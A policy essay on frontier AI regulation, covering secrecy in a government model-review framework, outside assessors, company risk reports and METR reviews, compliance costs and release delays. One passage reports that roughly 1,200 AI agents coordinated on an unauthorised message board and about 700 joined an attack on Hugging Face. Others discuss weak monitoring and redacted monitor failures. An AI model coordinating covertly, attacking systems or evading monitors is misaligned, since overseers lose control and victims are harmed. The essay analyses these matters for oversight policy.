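Details of a weakness need protection too. If Commerce had published Amazon's findings about Fable 5 on 12 June, attackers could have tried the same technique on other companies' models, which were still on sale. Even a list of trusted partners is of some use to a thief, because it shows which hospitals and banks have access to a powerful hacking tool. Companies will probably tell reviewers less about their failures if they expect that information to become public.

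None of these arguments for secrecy applies to procedure. A developer can't train a model to get around a deadline, and an attacker gains little from knowing which agency makes the decision or how a company can object to it. The need to keep a weakness secret also fades with time. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Under that standard, the government could have explained its June order by mid-September, more than two months after Anthropic installed its new filter.

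### What could be published

The easiest remedy is to publish the framework with the sensitive passages redacted. Companies would then know how to request a review, what they must submit and how long the review takes.

Selecting trusted partners needs its own rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes that the standards institute NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualifies, and a rejected applicant could cite the criteria when contesting the decision. Publishing them would make favouritism easier to spot, even if the government kept the partners' names secret.

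The government could publish a short summary of each decision, giving the dates of the review, the kinds of danger it tested for, what it asked the company to change, and whether the company agreed. Such summaries would have settled much of the argument about whether the review is voluntary in practice. Over time, they would also reveal any pattern, such as longer reviews for companies that had criticised the administration. They would have to be specific, since "national security concerns" would fit almost any decision.

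When material can't be published even in summary, the remedy is to have someone outside the agency read it in confidence. Congress has committees that handle classified information, and the original FRONTIER Act would have sent Congress a copy of every emergency order. But legislators may not have the staff to find a mistake in a classified test, and if they do find one, they can't describe it to voters.

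Judges can also read withheld records in private. In a freedom-of-information case, the judge decides only whether an exemption applies, so a badly designed framework can lawfully stay secret. A judge hearing a challenge to an order could consider whether the evidence supports the order, but the one on Fable 5 ended too soon for that.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It wants the Defense Department to designate federally funded research centres as assessors. These laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers because their contracts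 restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use.

This is a good answer to the complaint that companies pay their own auditors, but a weaker one to distrust of the government, because the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Anthropic, which has been fighting the Pentagon in court since March, might not regard them as neutral. A laboratory sponsored by the Energy Department would be further removed. The extra step would also take time, and a review lasts only 30 days, so the assessors would need to work alongside the agencies from the first day.

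### How useful companies' safety reports have been

Companies have sometimes disclosed far more about themselves than the government has about its review. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. The same day METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy cites this as an example of prompt disclosure that helps others learn. Outsiders got a detailed account of a serious security failure within about six weeks, though OpenAI chose which groups to invite.

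Routine safety reports are a harder test, because a company writes them to show that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, sets out its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, then lists ways the case could be wrong. This structure lets critics challenge one claim at a time. The report also contains embarrassing material. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) highlights a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

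METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) compares the company's internal version of the report with the public one. The reviewers' best guess in October was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

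The public version therefore made Anthropic's monitoring look better than it was. Anthropic may well have had a good reason for the redactions, since examples of what its monitors miss could help someone evade them. But those are also the examples a reviewer most needs. Redactions made for security will tend to remove failures and leave successes, even if the company is honest. A government that publishes redacted test results will have the same problem.

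Other METR reviews reached mixed verdicts. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR saw non-public material in all these cases. Outsiders can examine the argument in a published report, but they need access to such material to check it properly.

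The terms of that access have improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it but did neither, although METR made minor changes after the company's comments. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and it has no veto over their published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic could still remove non-public information from the November review, but METR was free to disclose any removals and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

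METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, nothing the companies redacted was important to the conclusions. Governments could easily do the same. An assessor with security clearance who had read the file on Fable 5 could state whether the secret evidence supported the order without revealing that evidence.

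Such a statement is only as reliable as the person making it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and it works in a building that also houses some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's critical findings suggest that the ties haven't silenced it. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, which gives METR a reason to soften its criticism. The SAFE AI Act would avoid that problem by placing government evaluators inside the companies by law.

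## Effects on competition and innovation

Evaluators inside AI companies cost money, as do the tests and documents that other controls require. A small developer has to write much the same documents as a large one, so part of this cost is fixed, and a control that costs OpenAI very little could ruin a start-up. Developers can also lose money through delays, uncertainty about what the government will do next, and getting access to a model or learning the rules later than their competitors.

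### The fixed cost of compliance

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest rules for general-purpose models that the EU was then considering. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months to test a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and somewhat longer for larger models. It then added the cost of outside evaluators, documentation and a quality management system.

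| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Investment in the largest model is 33 times that in the smallest, but the compliance cost is only 1.7 times as high. Compliance cost as a share of investment is therefore about 19 times higher for the smallest model.

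Even 1.34% is small, but it may be too low. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, counted the full price of chips as a development cost, although a developer could reuse them for its next model. The European Commission estimates that training a 10^25 FLOP model costs tens of millions of euros. If training costs €50 million, compliance would equal about 2% of that cost instead of 0.42%.

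Licensing would probably cost more than these rules. Suppose a safety case, better security and repeated testing cost €20 million per model. That would be 1% of the investment in the largest model and 33% in the smallest. A developer could absorb 1%, but 33% would keep many companies out of the market, so a licensing law needs a threshold that exempts them.

American estimates for reporting duties are lower still. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) examined the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule under Biden's Executive Order 14110. The department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Trade groups called that far too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and their estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. These estimates are weak evidence, but at $200 an hour even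 the highest comes to $228,000, less than 0.05% of the $500 million revenue threshold for California's heavier duties.

Funding a regulator through equal fees would also take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a proposed state commission to oversee frontier developers would cost tens of millions of dollars a year and be funded mostly by fees and penalties. If five companies split $50 million equally, each would pay $10 million. That is 2% of sales for a company at California's revenue threshold, and about 0.015% for one with Anthropic's recent sales. Fees proportional to revenue would remove the difference.

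CSIS describes a federal law that overrides state laws as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The reduction would be modest if states keep copying one another's laws, as New York copied California's, because a developer can then reuse most of its paperwork.

### What a wait costs

A release delay matters more if a model has a short commercial life. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after it opened GPT-5.6 to everyone. Older models usually stay on sale after a successor arrives, so six months is a reasonable longer estimate of a model's commercial life.

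Rivals also improve during the wait. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this length doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, on mostly software tasks. Over a wait of d days it therefore grows by a factor of

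2^(d/110)

| Wait | Share of a 2.5-month life | Share of a 6-month life | Growth in time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 days (Fable 5 offline) | 25% | 10% | 13% |
| 30 days (Order 14409, at most) | 39% | 16% | 21% |
| 45 days (AI Safety Board bill) | 59% | 25% | 33% |
| 90 days (May draft of the order) | 118% | 49% | 76% |

A 90-day wait is longer than the time between the two Opus releases. If a company waited that long and its rivals didn't, it could face competing models at launch that handle tasks 76% longer than the best models could handle when its wait began.

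These shares overstate the harm from a rule that covers every developer. If every new model is delayed by 30 days, its replacement is too, so each model stays on the market as long as before. Users get every model a month later, but no developer falls behind another. A delay distorts competition when only some companies have to wait, or when reviewers take longer over one company's model than another's.

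The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of up to 10% either way would put the figure for a 90-day wait between 68% and 88%.

Customers may not lose that much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI observed, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October. The growth column is therefore better read as an upper limit on what customers lose from a delay.

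For a large developer, a month's delay can cost hundreds of times as much as the paperwork. Anthropic's revenue is about $185 million a day. If a new model brought in a fifth of that, a 30-day delay would cost the company about $1.1 billion in sales. Even if customers made up nine-tenths of that by using older models or buying later, it would lose about $110 million.

A start-up has fewer sales to lose but may have nothing else to sell. If it has $100 million in the bank and spends $20 million a month, it can survive for five months, and a 90-day review would use up three of them. Investors might lend it more, but probably on worse terms than they would offer a company with a product on the market.

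Regulators can shorten the delay before release without dropping any tests by starting their review during training, as in Salvador's licensing design. The White House asks for nearly finished models, so almost the whole review adds to the delay.

### The June shutdown and the cost of surprise

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted foreigners' access, but American businesses lost the models too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool, sales platform and automated agent that sent requests to either model, and to disable or redirect it. Some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company could have depended on Fable 5 without choosing it.

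Customers could move to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, but the law firm warned that they might first have to check it against their contracts, data-handling rules and industry regulations. Those checks can delay a switch at a bank or hospital. Companies with foreign staff also had to work out who could reach the restricted models, directly or through another program.

The order came when Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers could have built much around it. The same order after six months would probably have interrupted far more work.

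The shutdown did Anthropic no obvious lasting harm. Fable 5 returned on the first day of the third quarter, and the company's revenue that quarter was about twelve times that of a year earlier. This growth doesn't show what Anthropic would have earned without the order, or what its customers lost. OpenAI could offer those customers its existing models, but it was poorly placed to win them over with its newest, GPT-5.6, which was available to only about 20 companies until 9 July.

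The uncertainty affected even developers that received no order. Technology executives complained that conflicting directives from the White House and the Commerce Department had made the rules opaque and unpredictable, according to a CNN report carried by NBC Palm Springs, *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model*.

People who prefer general rules often argue that a predictable wait costs less than a sudden order. Whether it does depends on how likely the order is and how much worse a surprise is than a planned delay. Let q be the chance of a shutdown, d its length in days, and k the damage from one surprise day relative to one planned day. A shutdown is then the more expensive prospect, compared with a certain 30-day wait, when

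q × d × k > 30

With a 20% chance of a 19-day shutdown, k would have to be about 8. That seems high for most customers, though perhaps not for one whose product stops working. So if developers could count on shutdowns being that short and rare, many would sensibly prefer them to a compulsory month-long wait.

But nobody knew on 12 June how long the order would last. If a developer has to plan for a 90-day order, k needs to be only about 1.7, which is easy to believe. The argument for predictable rules therefore rests mostly on uncertainty about when an order will end, and officials could remove much of that uncertainty by putting an expiry date on every order.

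### Who gets models and rules first

Early access gives some companies an advantage over others in their industries. JPMorganChase had Claude Mythos Preview eight weeks before Anthropic announced its second, larger group of partners. The bank could use the model to find and repair flaws that a smaller bank still had, though not to design new financial products. Those repairs are an advantage because attackers tend to look for easier targets.

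Google and Microsoft, also in the first group, sell their own AI models, so they got a close look at a competitor's best product. Excluding them would have been worse, because billions of people use their software. Widening access quickly is the better remedy, but Executive Order 14409 sets no target number or deadline for giving access to the hospitals and small banks it is meant to help.

Restricting access by nationality puts whole countries at a disadvantage. Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations, so a European power company with the same kinds of software flaws as those organisations could not use the model to find them.

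Developers also had unequal access to the rules. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) relays a Semafor report that the White House generally excluded smaller and open-source companies when it previewed its review framework in August. A developer that doesn't learn what the testers want until its model is finished can't prepare during training, and may have to redo work while the model earns nothing.

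The complaint is stronger for some of these companies than for others. Developers of open-weight models missed the briefing, but they apparently aren't subject to the review either. They still have reason to want to see the framework's text, since officials could extend it to them. A small company with a strong closed model is in the worst position, because the framework may apply to it and it hasn't been told how.

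### Evidence from medical devices

Medical devices offer some of the best evidence on how approval affects innovation, because the FDA has decades of records. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compared the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to market with the companies that followed. The pioneers spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in review, which implies roughly 28 months, compared with 21 for followers. Stern estimated that a delay of that length adds more than 7% to the cost of bringing the device to market.

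Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that approvals of new medical devices were delayed largely because neither the FDA nor applicants knew what evidence would be enough. The technology's novelty explained little of the delay. When the FDA published guidance on nine kinds of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months.

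Small companies seem to avoid going first. Stern found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. Small companies may have avoided the longer review, but they also have smaller research budgets, so the approval process probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

Earlier studies found the opposite pattern for drugs, where being early brought a regulatory advantage. Stern, quoted in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, attributes this to drugs being "a relatively homogeneous category of products". Frontier models resemble drugs in that most are built in similar ways, so a regulator could reuse many tests from one model to the next. A model with an ability that nobody has tested before is more like a device. The 7.2-month figure can't be applied to AI, where the whole review might last 30 days. The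 finding about guidance probably can, and it suggests that the White House is slowing reviews unnecessarily by keeping its framework secret.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) measures the effect of easier approval by comparing established types of medical device that the FDA moved into a lighter regulatory category with similar types that it moved later or not at all. Lighter rules led to more and better new technology, especially from small firms and those with little experience of regulation. More companies entered the market, and procedures that used the devices became cheaper. This is evidence that approval rules favour incumbents. But the FDA relaxed the rules for devices it already knew well, and nobody has that kind of experience with a model that can break into operating systems.

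Testing also helps buyers learn which products work. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used the difference between strict American and looser European medical device rules to weigh that learning against higher entry costs and later access. They couldn't distinguish the US policy from the one that would maximise the total benefit to buyers and sellers, and they thought Europe could gain from more testing. The case for testing may be stronger for frontier AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought the model.

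### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows that a costly rule covering almost everyone can reduce both the number of existing products and the rate of new releases. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

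Most of the apps that disappeared had few users. The drop in new apps was a greater loss, because the number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers evidently can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages half of them also discourages many of the good ones. In the study's model, the long-run benefit to consumers falls by 32%, not counting any gain in privacy.

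An important weakness of the study is that it lacks a good comparison group of apps unaffected by the GDPR, because the law applies to any company that handles Europeans' data. The researchers rely mainly on timing and on a similar fall in new apps in Apple's store. A survey of 650 German developers supports their explanation. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

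The law also helped the largest companies, at least for a while. *Privacy and Market Concentration* tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. The effect had faded overall by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

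For most businesses, the costs were smaller. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues compared EU firms with similar American ones and found that the law raised the cost of data by 22%. Total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data made up a small part of them.

These results are a poor guide to the effects of today's frontier laws, which apply to a few rich companies rather than hundreds of thousands of app makers. They give no reason to expect that a third of frontier developers will quit because of SB 53. The results would be relevant if a licensing law also covered companies that fine-tune or build on frontier models. Many of those companies are small and, like app makers, can't know beforehand which of their products will succeed.

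### Large companies and careful ones

Opponents of licensing say it would protect the companies that already lead. At the frontier, the cost of compliance is too small to do that. A developer that can find €2 billion to train a model won't be deterred by a licence that costs €20 million. Large companies' experience with officials could be a bigger advantage. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on the draft White House framework, and a newcomer will face standards that its competitors helped to write.

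A threshold protects small companies only while they stay small or inefficient. As training gets cheaper, more of them will be able to build models with the abilities that worry regulators, and a capability-based rule would then cover them. Lawmakers could exempt these companies and accept the danger, or help with the cost of complying, such as with free government testing. Helping seems better, because a small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's.

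Supporters of licensing reply that it rewards companies for investing in safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues similarly for disclosure, on the grounds that good records of how a company manages risk can lower its costs. Courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just what is common, so a company with such records is easier to defend. A licence goes further by removing the advantage of skipping tests. In the earlier example of two companies racing to release, a law that made both finish their tests would triple their profits.

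*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the widespread belief that oversight slows AI development so much that countries must give up safety to compete. The cost estimates above suggest that paperwork alone would not slow development that much, but they are little help in judging the effect of long reviews. Supporters of licensing often point out that it can help careful companies compete with careless ones, while critics often point out that it can help large companies compete with small ones.

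### The race with China

A wait before release threatens the American lead over China less than critics of strict rules often suggest, because a developer can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one. Even if Chinese developers could match a new American model in six months, a 30-day wait would leave that model on sale for five months before they caught up.

A wait before release may slow competitors that distil American models, because they can't start until they have access to the new model. But lost sales leave American developers less money for chips, and a 90-day delay for every American model would make Chinese alternatives much more attractive to customers.

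Limits on training or internal use are a more serious concern. If the government capped how fast a company's models could improve, as the SAFE AI Act would allow, the most advanced American models would themselves fall behind unless China accepted similar limits. That may be worth accepting to avoid losing control of AI, but supporters should admit that it is a much greater sacrifice than a month's wait.

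Sudden orders give businesses abroad a reason to keep an open-weight model, often a Chinese one, as a backup, since nobody can switch off a copy on their own computers. In June, these businesses learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight because of their nationality. A published rule with a fixed waiting period would worry them less, even if it kept new models from them for longer in total.

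China's approval rule is unlikely to delay the release of Chinese open-weight models, because it doesn't appear to apply to weights posted for download. A Chinese developer can therefore reach foreign users faster than it can launch a service in China.

### When only some companies wait

Voluntary standards favour companies that ignore them, as long as customers and officials don't punish those companies. A company that skips a 30-day review while its rivals complete one gains a month, more than a third of the time between the two Opus releases. Delaying training puts a company at a greater disadvantage. Anthropic delayed its next training run for six weeks, during which the time horizon of the best models would grow by about 30% on METR's trend.

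A company with several successful products can absorb the loss from delaying a release to keep a voluntary commitment, and may recover some of it from customers who care about reliability. A company that has fallen behind has less reputation to lose and more to gain from launching early, so voluntary commitments are weakest for the companies most tempted to break them. A compulsory wait would remove the advantage of launching early for any developer that sells its models in the United States, but not for one that posts its weights from abroad.
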